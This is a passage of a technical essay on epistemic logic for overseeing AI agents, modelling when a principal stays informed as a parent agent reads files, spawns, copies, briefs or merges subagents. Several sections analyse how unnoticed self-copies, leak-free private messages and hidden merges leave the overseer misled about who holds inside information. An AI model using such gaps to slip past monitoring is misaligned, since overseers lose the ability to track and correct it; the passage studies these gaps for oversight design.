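|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful report that s knows whether q | 4 | 4 | Informed |
| Silence, although reporting is a duty | 12 | 4 | Uninformed |

The report is as reliable as before, because a parent agent that isn't monitoring could not truthfully make it. But silence is no longer useful evidence, since a dutiful parent agent may have seen nothing because it wasn't looking. A duty to report therefore reassures the principal only if the principal also knows what the parent agent can see.

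The remedy that Nalls and Bjorndahl propose moves the agents' powers of observation out of the action model and into the worlds. Each agent i has a function fᵢ, which assigns to every world w a relation between events. That relation contains (e, f) if, in w, agent i could not rule out f when e happens. The second clause of the update becomes:

(w, e) Rᵢ (v, f) if and only if w Rᵢ v and (e, f) is in fᵢ(w)

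Carl's announcement now needs only two events, "passed" and "not passed". Bob's function separates them in worlds where he speaks French and links them in the others. If Anne's French is also in doubt, her function takes the same form. An ordinary action model would then need eight events, one for each combination of what Carl says and who understands him. In the bank, the parent agent's function would separate a reading from *idle* in exactly the worlds where monitoring is on.

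An ordinary action model is the special case in which every fᵢ assigns the same relation to all worlds. This makes the objection precise, because no agent in the model can doubt what is the same in all worlds.

The preservation result still holds after the change. An agent still links two pairs only if it linked their worlds before, so agents have perfect recall, and a principal that knows that s knows whether q cannot lose that knowledge. The no-miracles property fails because Bob can tell the two announcements apart in some worlds but not in others.

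The remedy has limits. To preserve the logic of knowledge, Nalls and Bjorndahl require fᵢ to assign the same relation to any two worlds that agent i cannot tell apart. The principal can therefore be unsure what the parent agent can see, but not what the principal itself can see. Like the standard textbook, they also require every relation fᵢ assigns to be an equivalence relation. This rules out the unnoticed reading, and therefore any principal that is misled. The set of events is still fixed and known to all, so the problem with the regulator's decision remains.

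Van Benthem and colleagues partly solve that problem by adding a *protocol*, which lists the sequences of events that may happen. If the protocol is the same in every world, it is common knowledge. If it varies between worlds, agents can be unsure which events are possible. In one of their examples, a statement is true in two worlds that an agent cannot tell apart, but the protocol allows it to be announced in only one of them. A principal could similarly be unsure whether the bank's rules let s open a second file. The modeller must still have thought of the second file. If it has never occurred to the principal, the modeller can only represent it as something the principal wrongly rules out, as in the unnoticed reading.

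### Is a larger action model enough?

These results don't require a new logic, as defenders of ordinary action models can point out. If the principal is unsure whether monitoring is on, the modeller can add a fact for it and split the events accordingly. In the two cases that Nalls and Bjorndahl work through in full, their method yields the same model as the enlarged action model, apart from the labels. The twelve pairs and the sixteen pairs above also come from ordinary product updates.

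Nalls and Bjorndahl do not deny that enlargement can work. Part of their objection is philosophical. Carl makes the same announcement no matter who understands it, so an action model that splits it into several events is describing the listeners. This need not concern anyone who only wants correct results. They also complain that the choice of events is post hoc, which is a more serious problem, and enlarging the action model does not resolve it.

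Mistakes in the list of events also tend to make the principal seem to know more than it does. If the modeller leaves out something that the principal should have considered possible, the principal has fewer possibilities to rule out. Omitting the regulator's decision had this effect. Enlarging the action model removes the errors that the modeller has noticed, and everybody in the model then knows the longer list. A verdict of "informed" therefore deserves more suspicion than a verdict of "uninformed". It requires the modeller to have included every possibility that the principal cannot exclude, whereas two possibilities that the principal really cannot exclude, and that give different answers, are enough to show that it is uninformed.

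### Private messages without leaks

In *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) take a different approach to common knowledge of the model. They want one process in a distributed system to be able to send another a message that the rest do not detect. They worry that an ordinary update may leak information because it applies to the whole model, which all agents are supposed to know. Their solution is to give each agent's view its own part of the model, and to do the same for each agent's view of another agent's view.

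The modeller starts with a goal such as "p believes that s believes q", and a procedure builds the action model from it. The action model has one event for what actually happens, one for each "believes" in the goal, and one in which nothing happens, which covers everyone and everything the goal does not mention. Schlögl and colleagues prove that the update makes the goal true and leaves unrelated beliefs alone. The update makes an agent's beliefs inconsistent only if they already ruled out the new facts.

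An example with three brothers preparing for an exam question illustrates the method. None of them knows the answer, and each believes the others don't either. Loki falsely tells Balder that Thor has boasted of knowing it. Balder should then believe that both his brothers have settled on an answer, but remain undecided himself. An ordinary private message saying this would make Balder's beliefs inconsistent, because he was certain that neither brother knew the answer. The new method changes his beliefs about his brothers and leaves all three with consistent beliefs.

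Balder is in the same position as the misled principal, because both are certain that someone else is ignorant. Suppose that after the unnoticed reading, the principal receives the private message that s believes q. The procedure gives four events. The principal keeps all four *idle* pairs, because the message contains no facts about the takeover. But in each pair, the update removes s's links to worlds where q is false. The principal now believes that s believes q, and its beliefs are consistent. The public announcement failed because it deleted the worlds the principal considered possible, whereas this update keeps those worlds and changes s's beliefs in them.

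The correction leads the principal to believe only that s *believes* q, not that s knows it. In two of the four pairs no price has been agreed, so s is wrong. The update also makes the principal give up its earlier view that s had no false beliefs about q. If the principal knows that s reads only reliable files, it should conclude instead that a price has been agreed.

The procedure also accepts only goals made up of statements about what agents believe, joined by "and". It cannot yet handle "s believes q or s believes not-q", because there is more than one way to make that true. Nor can it handle "s does not believe q", because creating ignorance may conflict with beliefs an agent already has. Schlögl and colleagues leave both for later work. A compliance officer would most want these two messages, because the first shows that s has an opinion without revealing which, and the second shows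 that s has not formed one.

The method does help keep the models small. Its update keeps only the pairs connected to the actual one by a chain of links, and Schlögl and colleagues prove that this never changes what the agents believe. In their example of a repeated private message, ordinary updates grow the model from two worlds to three, then five, then nine, while the new update keeps it at three.

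The designer of a distributed system wants to eliminate leaks, but a message without leaks is a problem for oversight, because a leak may be the only sign the principal gets that s has learned something. If the parent agent privately tells s that a price has been agreed, the goal is "s believes q", and the procedure leaves all the principal's beliefs unchanged. A principal that believed s to be ignorant still believes this and is now misled.

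## Creating a subagent

In the product update, an agent's links after an event combine its earlier links between worlds with its links between events. An agent that did not exist before the event had no links between worlds, so it has none afterwards, whatever the action model contains. The action models in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* also cannot add or remove agents or objects, though they can change what is true of them.

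A modeller can get round this by including every future subagent in the model from the start. Before its creation, a subagent s is dormant. Its accessibility relation links all worlds to each other, so it knows nothing about the takeover, and the fact "a has created s" is false. An event that makes this fact true and passes some information to s then represents the creation of s. An ordinary action model that can change facts can express this event, but the modeller has to know in advance how many subagents the parent agent could create. All agents in the model also know the list of names, so even a principal that has never heard of s would know that such an agent might exist.

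### Adding agents to the model

*Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, by Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, extends the action model instead. Its *agent-update frame* has the usual events, preconditions and links between events, plus two new kinds of link for each agent. An adding link from event e means that e adds the agent, and a removing link means that e removes it. An agent exists at a world if it considers at least one world possible there. The logic models belief, and it requires every agent's relation to be transitive but does not require it to be reflexive or serial.

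What a new agent believes depends partly on who is watching. Singh and colleagues call an existing agent an *observer* of e if its only link from e leads back to e, so that it knows exactly which event is happening. Their *sum-product update* forms pairs of worlds and events as before. Agent i considers (v, f) possible at (w, e) if one of the following links, or a chain of them, leads from (w, e) to (v, f):

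- **Unforgotten.** Agent i linked w to v and links e to f, and no removing link for i leads from e to f.
- **Ascribed.** The worlds w and v are the same, and an adding link for i leads from e to f.
- **Inherited.** The events e and f are the same, and at least one observer of e linked w to v.

Ascribed and inherited links exist only for agents that the event adds. For all other agents, the update is an ordinary product update, except that it may remove some links.

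Singh and colleagues illustrate inheritance with a new warden who arrives at a dormitory in front of all the residents and a security guard. The guard believes a certain fact and the residents do not. The warden inherits everyone's links, and so considers both the guard's world and the residents' world possible. The warden therefore has no belief about the disputed fact, but shares whatever the whole group believes, such as who lives in the building. Singh and colleagues compare this to reading the group's webpage.

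In another example, a new resident, Tom, moves into one hall. The warden, the guard and the people in that hall see him arrive. The other residents do not, so their links lead from Tom's arrival to an event in which nothing happens. Tom inherits links only from those who saw him. The others keep their earlier beliefs, and Tom does not exist in any of the worlds they consider possible.

The same machinery can represent an agent that exists only in somebody's mind. Singh and colleagues use the example of *The Gruffalo*, a children's story in which a mouse frightens a fox by inventing a monster that eats foxes. The actual event adds no agent, but the fox's link leads to an event that adds the gruffalo, and the modeller specifies that the gruffalo likes to eat foxes. Afterwards the fox believes the gruffalo exists, but the mouse does not. Similarly, if a parent agent falsely reported that it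 had created a compliance checker, the principal would believe in a subagent that does not exist.

Introducing an agent can also weaken its existing beliefs. In a variant of the first example, the warden believes a fact, meets residents who do not, and becomes unsure about it. The residents do not inherit anything from the warden. The preservation result for positive formulas does not cover the introduced agent, because the introduction gives that agent new links.

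### A copy that the principal does not see

The following applications to the bank do not come from the literature. Suppose neither s nor t exists yet, and the parent agent a has read in the file whether there is an agreed price (q) while the principal p watched. As in the seen reading, a links w₁ with w₂ and w₃ with w₄, while p links all four worlds.

Now a creates s as a full copy of itself, and the principal notices nothing. The frame has two events, both possible in every world. The event *copy* adds s, by an adding link from *copy* to itself, and in the event *idle* nothing happens. The parent agent can tell the two apart. The principal's links from both lead to *idle*, as in the unnoticed reading. There are eight pairs, and since a is the only observer of *copy*, s inherits a's links and nobody else's:

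- At (w₁, copy) and (w₂, copy), s considers these two pairs possible, so it knows q.
- At (w₃, copy) and (w₄, copy), s considers these two pairs possible, so it knows not-q.
- At the four *idle* pairs, s has no links, so it does not exist.

The actual pair is (w₁, copy). Neither a nor p has learned anything about the takeover, and s was never ignorant of it. Yet two agents now know q instead of one. A principal that monitored its system for events in which an agent learns something, such as opening a file, would find nothing after the original reading. The second holder of the information matters to the bank however it came about, because the insider-trading defences depend on who was aware of the information rather than how many times anyone read it.

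The test from the takeover example now returns "informed" about an agent that the principal has never heard of. Under the truth clause, an agent with no links "knows" everything, so Kwₛq is true at the actual pair and at all four *idle* pairs, which are the only ones the principal considers possible.

One fix is to test the stronger formula "s exists and knows whether q", which is true at the actual pair and false at the four *idle* pairs. The principal then counts as misled, though that label does not fit perfectly. In the muddy children example, child C had a false belief about A, whom C knew well. The principal has no belief about s at all, which the model can represent only as a belief that s does not exist.

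### Who watches and whose knowledge a subagent gets

The parent agent a could instead create s with a short brief that gives it a task but doesn't mention the takeover. If the principal does not notice, a is again the only observer, so s again inherits all of a's links and knows q. The inheritance rule gives a briefed subagent everything its creator believes.

The modeller can correct this with ascribed links, which add possibilities. For example, adding links can lead from the creation to two imagined events that also add s, one making q true and the other making q false, so that subagent s considers both answers possible. This is a roundabout way to model a brief that doesn't mention the price.

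The opposite problem arises when a makes a full copy of itself and the principal sees it do so. Both are observers of *copy*, so s inherits the links of both. The principal linked all four worlds, so s links all four too and does not know whether q. In the model, the principal's watching keeps s from receiving information that a real copy of a would have. The test returns "informed" because the principal correctly believes that the s in the model is ignorant, but the same belief about a real copy would be wrong.

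Ascribed links cannot correct this error, because s already considers too many worlds possible and they can only add more.

The result also changes if the principal merely suspects the creation. The principal's links then lead from *copy* to both *copy* and *idle*, so it is no longer an observer, and s inherits only from a. As a result, s would know q if the principal suspected the creation, but not if the principal were certain of it. The way software copies a context could not produce this difference.

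Even a principal that knows q can prevent s from inheriting that belief. Suppose that a and p both know q, but p cannot tell whether a knows q. Then p considers a world possible in which a considers not-q possible. Since inherited links can form a chain, s also considers not-q possible. So s inherits a belief only if the observers have common belief in it, meaning that they all believe it, all believe that they all believe it, and so on.

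Singh and colleagues devised the rule as a default for newcomers about whom little is known, such as a new member of a WhatsApp group, and not for copies. It is meant partly to settle questions such as whether a newly introduced gruffalo believes that grass is green, and they expect modellers to ascribe more specific beliefs directly. But the rule treats the observers both as the agents who know that the creation is happening and as the agents whose beliefs the new agent gets. These may well be the same people in a dormitory, but they usually differ when a parent agent creates a subagent, since the principal may watch without contributing to the subagent's beliefs.

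It follows that a model of delegation has to specify separately who watches and whose knowledge the subagent receives. This conclusion, and the change to the update below, are inferences from the examples and not results from the literature. For each event e that adds an agent, let the modeller choose a *source relation* Sₑ, which links two worlds if the information handed over does not distinguish them. The inherited links then become:

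(w, e) links to (v, e) if and only if w Sₑ v

For a full copy, Sₑ is the same as the parent agent's relation. For a brief that contains nothing about the takeover, Sₑ links all four worlds. In every case, Sₑ must link any two worlds that the parent links, because the parent cannot pass on a distinction it cannot draw. What the principal sees affects only the principal's own links.

With this change, the test for "s exists and knows whether q" gives the following results:

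| What the principal can tell | Full copy | Short brief |
|---|---|---|
| That a has created s, and what a handed over | Informed | Informed |
| That a has created s, but not what a handed over | Uninformed | Uninformed |
| What a would hand over, but not whether a has created s | Uninformed | Informed |
| Nothing, and it assumes that nothing happened | Misled | Informed |

The second row is probably the most important for oversight. Its frame has two events, *copy* and *brief*, and the principal knows that one of them is happening but not which. Of the eight pairs, s knows whether q in the four with *copy* but not in the four with *brief*, so the principal can't tell whether s knows. This could be true of every subagent, even if the principal has a complete list of them.

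In the third row, for a short brief, the principal is informed only because it knows that any subagent would have received a brief. If it cannot rule out a copy, the frame needs all three events, there are twelve pairs, and the principal is uninformed. In the fourth row, again for a short brief, the principal is right that no subagent s knows whether q, but it believes this only because it believes that there is no s.

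### Some subagent, or this subagent

A principal that has never heard of s could still answer the question "does any subagent know whether q?". Standard epistemic logic cannot directly express this question, because it attaches each knowledge operator to a particular agent. In *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names*, Bílková, Christoff and Roy (2021) study a logic that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern introduced for such cases. Its knowledge operators use names instead of particular agents. Several agents can share a name, and a name can belong to different agents in different worlds. One operator means "somebody with name n knows" and another means "everybody with name n knows".

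Let the name be "subagent". After the unnoticed copy, somebody with this name knows q at the actual pair. At the four *idle* pairs nobody has the name, so nobody with the name knows anything. The principal therefore believes that no subagent knows whether q, and it is misled. This is the same result as before, but the question no longer mentions s. (Bílková and colleagues require reflexive links, which a misled principal lacks, but the truth clauses for their operators do not depend on this.)

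The operator for "everybody" would be a bad choice here because it is trivially true of an empty group. In one of their examples, a world contains no internet trolls, so all trolls there know that Donald Trump was impeached and also know that he was not. Similarly, a principal that believes it has no subagents also believes that all of them know q.

Members of a group can be unsure who belongs to it. Bílková and colleagues describe a world where some troll knows a fact, yet no troll knows that some troll knows it, because the one who knows it cannot tell that she is a troll. A full copy of a parent agent might be in this position if its context still described it as the parent. If asked whether any subagent knew the price, it could leave itself out without meaning to deceive.

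Someone may also need to know *which* subagent knows q. The logic of names cannot express this, because it cannot distinguish between agents with the same name. *Term-modal logic* can, because the label on a knowledge operator may be a variable. If x ranges over subagents and ∃x means "there is an x such that", two different claims are possible:

- Kₚ∃x Kwₓq: the principal knows that some subagent knows whether q.
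- ∃x KₚKwₓq: there is a subagent of whom the principal knows that it knows whether q.

Philosophers call the claim about some unspecified subagent *de dicto* (about the statement) and the claim about a particular one *de re* (about the thing). In an example from *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning*, three agents know that a box has a colour but do not know which colour.

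For the bank, suppose a has created s and t with short briefs and now lets exactly one of them read the file. The principal knows this but cannot tell which subagent read it. Either subagent may read either answer, so there are four possible events. Each world allows two of them, which gives eight world-event pairs, and the principal links them all. In four pairs s knows whether q, and in the other four t does. The principal is therefore uninformed about both s and t, but it knows that some subagent knows whether q.

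What the parent agent must report depends on which kind of knowledge the principal needs. A report that one subagent has read the file removes none of the eight pairs. A report that s has read it removes the four in which t did, and the principal is then informed about both. *De Re Updates* (2021) draws this distinction more generally, pairing "announcing that" with "knowing that" and "announcing what" with "knowing what". A compliance officer with only *de dicto* knowledge can still protect the bank by keeping every subagent away from trading decisions, but needs *de re* knowledge to keep away only the one that read the file.

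*Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (2019) points out that *de re* claims are in general stronger than *de dicto* ones. If agents can come into existence, however, whether this holds depends on how the logic treats absent agents. After the unnoticed copy, s exists at the actual pair but at none of the pairs the principal considers possible. If the logic counts absent agents as knowing everything, KₚKwₛq is true, and so is the *de re* claim that there is a subagent of whom the principal knows that it knows whether q. But the *de dicto* claim that the principal knows that some subagent knows whether q is false, because the principal doesn't believe that any subagents exist.

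Logics differ in how they treat absent agents. In *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) and in the work of Singh and colleagues, absent agents know everything. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) requires an agent to be present before it can know anything. *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* (2025) restricts the language so that only variables, which refer only to living agents, can label a knowledge operator. An agent's name can appear only in an operator that assigns the agent to a variable. Requiring presence is safer for oversight, because otherwise the principal counts as knowing things about subagents that it does not know exist.

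A name in a log raises one more difficulty, because someone can know a name without being able to identify its bearer. In an example from Wang and Seligman's *When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (2018), Bob kills Adam in front of a passer-by, Charles, and Dave hears about it on the news. Charles could pick the killer out of a line-up but might not know his name, while Dave knows the name but could not pick him out. In their logic, an agent knows who Bob is if the name "Bob" refers to the actual Bob in every world the agent considers possible.

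A principal that reads "subagent 2 opened the file" is in Dave's position. It knows that whichever agent has this label knows whether q, but it may be unable to tell which running program that is, or whether the same program is now advising the trading desk under another label. If the principal instead sees a program open the file without learning its label, it is in Charles's position and could not look up that program in the log afterwards.

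### What a computer can check

Given the starting model and the frame, a program can compute the answers by model checking, which means deciding whether a formula is true at a given world of a given model. This is easy for a single creation, because the updated model has at most one pair for each combination of world and event. Sequences are harder, because each further update can multiply the number of pairs.

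Singh and colleagues state that a program can check a formula in polynomial time if it contains no choice between alternative updates, and that polynomial memory is enough if it does. Polynomial time means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Their claim about time is too strong for sequences of arbitrary length. Agent-update frames include ordinary action models as a special case, and *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) lists the problem for these models as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Singh and colleagues cite this lower bound themselves. The bound and their claim could both be true only if every problem solvable with polynomial memory could also be solved in polynomial time, which few computer scientists believe. Their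 result about memory avoids this conflict and matches the known bound for a fixed set of agents.

They also consider satisfiability, which asks whether *any* starting model would make a formula true. A bank could use it to check whether a certain kind of creation could ever leave a principal misled. Singh and colleagues give an algorithm that needs polynomial memory for formulas without choices and nondeterministic exponential time for the rest. It uses axioms to rewrite a formula until no updates remain. But the axiom for a newcomer's beliefs counts only single inherited links, while the definition of the update also counts chains. If one observer links world u to v, another links v to w, and neither links u to w, the newcomer considers w possible at u by the definition but not by the axiom. The result therefore needs repair before anyone relies on it for such cases.

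Large models are a practical obstacle even when the set of agents is fixed. A standard model lists every possible world. Behnke and colleagues describe symbolic models, which instead store a formula for which worlds are possible and another for what each agent can tell apart, and can be exponentially smaller. Model checking on symbolic models is PSPACE-complete even without any events, but in benchmarks the existing software for them outperforms programs that list the worlds. They advise modellers to describe a system in symbolic form from the start, because writing out the full model first may need too much memory. Their models have no operation for adding agents, so a modeller would have to include subagents from the start and treat them as dormant until they are created.

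Research on *open multi-agent systems*, where agents join and leave while the system runs, covers cases where nobody knows how many agents there will be. Researchers check whether a property holds throughout all possible runs, rather than computing one event at a time. An agent knows whatever is true in all reachable situations where it is present and has the same internal state as it does now. Because its knowledge depends on its current state, it can forget, unlike the agents in a product update.

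Belardinelli and colleagues allow infinitely many agents over time, with finitely many active at once. Their framework can express claims such as "at every moment, all agents then present know the price", even if the agents present change between moments. An agent in the framework does not generally know how many others are active or who they are, and neither does a principal whose parent agent can create subagents freely.

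No program can decide all such questions. Belardinelli and colleagues prove, however, that a finite model is enough under two conditions. The system must be bounded, so that the number of agents and data items present at once never exceeds some limit b. It must also be uniform, meaning that its behaviour depends on how the data are related and not on the particular values. The finite model then satisfies a given formula exactly when the original system does. It needs at least this many elements in total, and also this many agents of each type:

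2b + (constants in the formula) + max(variables in the formula, b × the largest number of parameters of any action)

Suppose there is one type of agent, at most ten agents and data items are present at once, the formula has one constant and two variables, and each action has at most one parameter. Then a model with 20 + 1 + 10 = 31 agents is enough, even if the parent agent keeps creating subagents forever. The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Belardinelli and colleagues leave how to construct one to later work and call it a major challenge for verifying open systems.

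Kouvaros and colleagues provide software, MCMAS-OP, for more restricted systems. They assume that all agents follow the same program, although they say that a finite number of different programs would also work. Only finitely many agents may join in any one run. Even with these restrictions, the general problem is undecidable, but it becomes decidable for *collective* systems, in which an agent's next state depends on which actions others perform but not on who performs them or how many do. The method turns the open system into closed ones by giving each agent two extra states, one for waiting to join and one for having left, much like the dormant subagents described earlier. It then checks the property for every possible number of agents at once. For systems in which only one action happens at a time, the procedure is sound but sometimes returns no answer.

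They tested the software on two small examples. In one, any number of robots move along a track of length four and must stop before its end. The program confirmed, among other things, that each robot always knows that no robot can ever enter the forbidden area. This model took 30 seconds to build and had 1.49 million reachable states. In the other, trains share a tunnel controlled by a traffic light. The program found that a red light may never turn green again, because a train can leave the system while in the tunnel. This model had only 45 states.

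Two of the restrictions matter for a parent agent that makes copies. Every newcomer starts in the same initial state, so s cannot begin with what a knows at that time. The modeller would have to add s without information and give it a's knowledge in a later step. In a collective system, it makes no difference who performs an action, so it is difficult to model a handover to one particular subagent.

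MCMAS-OP's language also allows quantifiers such as "for all agents" only at the beginning of a formula, which rules out "the principal knows that some subagent knows q". It allows "not" only in front of simple facts about an agent, never in front of "knows". With the principal as a second type of agent, the language could express that the principal knows that s knows whether q, but not that s does not know. A bank that wanted to prove that s does not know would have to use a substitute, such as that s has not opened the file. After an unseen copy, that substitute would be true even though s knew q.

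## Merging subagents and pooling what they know

A merger can produce an agent that knows more than any agent did before, whereas copying a parent agent gives a second agent information that one agent already had. Suppose subagent s has read whether the takeover price has been agreed (q), and subagent t has read whether the regulator will approve (r). The principal p watched both readings without seeing the answers. If the parent agent a merges the two subagents into a new agent m, m has both facts, which together are inside information.

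The pooling definitions and theorems below come from the literature, but the takeover calculations, the limit on what m can know and the construction of m do not.

### Distributed knowledge and resolution

After the two readings, subagent s can tell worlds apart only by q, so it links w₁ with w₂ and w₃ with w₄. Subagent t can tell them apart only by r, so it links w₁ with w₃ and w₂ with w₄. The principal and the parent agent still link all four worlds.

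Someone with both subagents' information could tell two worlds apart whenever either one can. Logicians therefore give a group G the *intersection* of its members' relations, which links two worlds only if every member's relation does. A formula φ is *distributed knowledge* in G, written D_G φ, if φ is true at every world that this intersection links to the actual one. The relations of s and t share only the links from each world to itself. At w₁, "q and r" is therefore distributed knowledge between s and t, although neither knows it.

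Distributed knowledge concerns the situation before anybody talks. Many authors describe it instead as what the members would know if they told each other everything. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, show why this is wrong with a Moore sentence, which states that something is true and agent 1 does not know it. In the takeover example, "r is true and s does not know r" has this form. At w₁, s and t together consider only w₁ possible, and the sentence is true there, so it is distributed knowledge between them. But s can never know it, and it becomes false as soon as t tells s that r is true.

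Ågotnes and Wáng define *resolution* to describe the situation after a group G pools what its members know. Every member of G gets the group's relation, everyone else keeps their own, and the worlds and facts stay the same. R_G φ means that φ is true in the resulting model. At w₁, s learns r through resolution with t. Ågotnes and Wáng also write that their formula becomes inconsistent if R replaces D. That claim is too strong, because if neither agent has any information about a fact, agent 1 still doesn't know it after they pool. However, pooling cannot make agent 1 *know* the Moore sentence.

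### A merger that the principal watches

Resolution assumes that outsiders know the group is pooling its information but not what the members learn. Ågotnes and Wáng compare this to seeing a group meet in a closed room. They prove the following for any agent i outside G:

R_G Kᵢφ if and only if Kᵢ R_G φ

After the group pools its knowledge, an outsider knows φ if and only if it knew beforehand that φ would be true after pooling. The axiom for knowledge after an event has the same form when an agent considers only one event possible.

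Suppose for now that s and t pool their information and both continue to exist. At each of the four worlds, pooling would let both subagents tell all four apart, so each would know whether q and whether r. The principal knew this beforehand, because it knew which fact each subagent had read, so afterwards it knows that both subagents know whether each fact holds. It has learned neither fact itself, since it still can't tell the four worlds apart.

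An ordinary action model gives the same result, but the modeller has to list everything the subagents might tell each other. *Communication Pattern Logic* (Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Anne knows whether one fact holds and Bill knows whether another does. A single exchange of all they know replaces four alternative announcements, one for each pair of answers. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a password could be any natural number. If one agent shares it with another, an ordinary action model needs infinitely many events to cover what a third agent considers possible.

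### A merger that the principal misses

Baltag and Smets model pooling that outsiders may not notice by attaching a *reading map* to each event in an action model. The map specifies whose information each agent reads, always including its own. After the update, agent i links (w, e) to (v, f) if it cannot tell e from f and if every agent whose information it read in e linked w to v. Resolution is the special case with a single event, in which all members of a group read each other's information.

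An undetected merger needs two events, *pool* and *idle*, which are both possible in every world, so there are eight pairs. Subagents s and t can tell the events apart. The principal's links between events follow the pattern of the suspected or the unnoticed reading. (Baltag and Smets require equivalence relations between events, which again excludes a principal that notices nothing.)

| What the principal knew before | If it watches the pooling | If it suspects pooling | If it notices nothing |
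|---|---|---|---|
| s knows whether q | Still knows this | Still knows this | Still believes this, correctly |
| s does not know whether r | Knows that this has changed | Cannot tell | Still believes this, wrongly |
| No subagent has both answers | Knows that this has changed | Cannot tell | Still believes this, wrongly |

The first row follows from the preservation result. The principal loses its knowledge of what the subagents do *not* know, which the bank needs to keep the two facts apart.

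A principal can also know that a merger is under way but not which messages have arrived. Castañeda and colleagues model messages that may fail to arrive. If s and t each send the other everything they know, there are four possible delivery outcomes, which combine with the four worlds to make 16 world-outcome pairs. Subagent s knows whether r in the eight pairs where t's message arrived. A principal that cannot see which messages arrived therefore cannot tell whether s has this knowledge, even if it saw the parent agent order the exchange.

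The order of mergers matters too. Ågotnes and Wáng prove that two poolings have the same result in either order if the groups have no member in common. Otherwise the result can differ. Suppose that s has read about the price, u has read about the regulator, and t has read nothing. If s and t pool first, and then t and u, u ends up with both answers and s with only one. In the reverse order, s has both and u has one. If a log lists the two poolings without their times, the principal can't tell from it whether s or u has both answers.

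Sometimes the principal can rule out a secret merger without watching. In *The Logic of Data Access and Data Exchanges*, Baltag and Smets (2026) add preconditions to reading events. In one of their examples, everyone knows that one agent may be hacking another's database if and only if she has found out the password. Suppose that s and t can pool only through a shared store that needs a password, and that the principal knows they don't have it. Then *pool* cannot happen in any world the principal considers possible, so the principal still knows that each subagent has only one answer. It no longer knows this if, as far as it can tell, a subagent might since have found the password.

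### What a merged agent can know

Pooling does not change the facts, so if φ is only about facts, a member of the group knows φ after pooling if and only if φ was distributed knowledge before. By the outsider principle, a principal that watches the merger can tell whether the merged agent knows φ, if and only if it could already tell whether φ was distributed knowledge.

The principal can work out a limit on what the merged subagent m knows from which questions subagents s and t can each answer, even without knowing the answers. If s can tell worlds apart only by the answer to one question and t only by the answer to another, m can know only facts that follow from the two answers. This limit holds even if the principal merely suspects a merger. It also holds however the subagents share their information, because a message the sender knows to be true rules out only worlds the sender had already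 ruled out.

The principal can still go wrong if it lost track of a subagent earlier, and the test for q and r may not reveal this. Suppose that t has read whether r, as before, and that s has either learned whether q and r have the same truth value or learned nothing, but the principal cannot tell which. In both cases s knows neither whether q nor whether r, so the principal counts as informed about both subagents and both facts. After the merger, m can work out q from r only if s had learned whether the two facts agree. The principal is therefore uninformed about whether m knows whether q, although it saw the merger and passed every test beforehand.

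A merger that the principal watches therefore does not by itself make the principal lose track. That happens either because the principal misses the merger or because it did not know what information the subagents had.

Knowing whether is also a coarse measure when the information is a number. In their 2026 paper, Baltag and Smets add formulas which state that a group can narrow a value down to at most N possibilities. They have passwords in mind, since an intruder with few enough candidates can try them all, but the same measure is useful for prices. Suppose s knows that the agreed price per share is a whole number of dollars from 41 to 50, and t knows that it is a multiple of seven. The merged agent, m, can narrow it down to 42 or 49. Neither subagent knew the price and m does not know it either, so a test for knowledge of the price gives the same result before and after the merge, even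 though m may know enough to trade on.

### Replacing two subagents with one

So far s and t have survived the pooling. A merger that replaces them with m takes three steps:

1. Subagents s and t pool their information, so each now links every world only to itself.
2. An event adds m, whose source relation is the new relation of s. The merged agent therefore knows whether q and whether r.
3. An event removes s and t, which leaves them with no links.

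If the principal watches all three, it learns about m and both facts. If it notices none of them, it believes that s and t still exist, each with one answer, and that m does not exist.

The second step uses the source relation introduced for copies and briefs, because the sum-product update's default rule, inheritance from all observers, gives the wrong result. Suppose s and t are the only observers and have not pooled what they know. At w₁, m inherits the link to w₂ from s and the link to w₃ from t. Since r is false at w₂ and q is false at w₃, m knows neither fact. A chain of inherited links also leads to w₄, so m does not even know that at least one of them is true.

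Inheritance takes the union of the observers' relations, whereas pooling takes the intersection. Singh and colleagues explicitly leave aside beliefs that a group holds only implicitly. *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (Shi, 2025) has notation for both operations, in which s · t is the distributed knowledge of s and t, and s + t is their common knowledge, which uses the union of their relations and chains of links within it. A merged agent should get s · t, but the default rule gives it s + t.

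Pooling first would solve this problem if s and t were the only observers, but the parent agent, which carries out the merger, is also an observer. It has read neither answer, so m would inherit its ignorance even if the principal saw nothing.

A modeller could also skip the first step and give m the intersection of the two relations directly. Then m knows the same facts, but s and t each know only one answer until they are removed. Here m resembles a third party with access to what every member of the group knows, which is one way Ågotnes and Wáng interpret distributed knowledge. Such an agent *can* know that r is true and s does not know r. This version is safer for the bank because, if the removal of s and t fails, one agent has the inside information instead of three.

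### Can messages do the pooling?

Resolution and reading maps don't specify how information gets from one agent to another. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares 12 definitions of distributed knowledge. The definitions differ in whether agents share formulas or information in any form, how many formulas they share, whether they take turns, and whether all members or only one must learn the result. Earlier work mostly used either the intersection of the members' relations or *full communication*, which counts φ as distributed knowledge only if it follows from formulas that individual members know. Full communication never yields more distributed knowledge than the intersection, but it can yield less.

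For example, suppose that s has an encryption key, which is 0 or 1, and t has an encrypted record of q. The record is correct if the key is 0 and reversed if it is 1. There are four worlds, one for each combination of q and the key. Subagent s links worlds with the same key, and t links worlds with the same record. No two worlds share both, so by intersection the merged agent knows whether q. But if the subagents can exchange only formulas about q and about what they know, neither can say anything that helps the other, because all worlds with the same value of q satisfy the same formulas. If their language also has a word for the key, s can state it.

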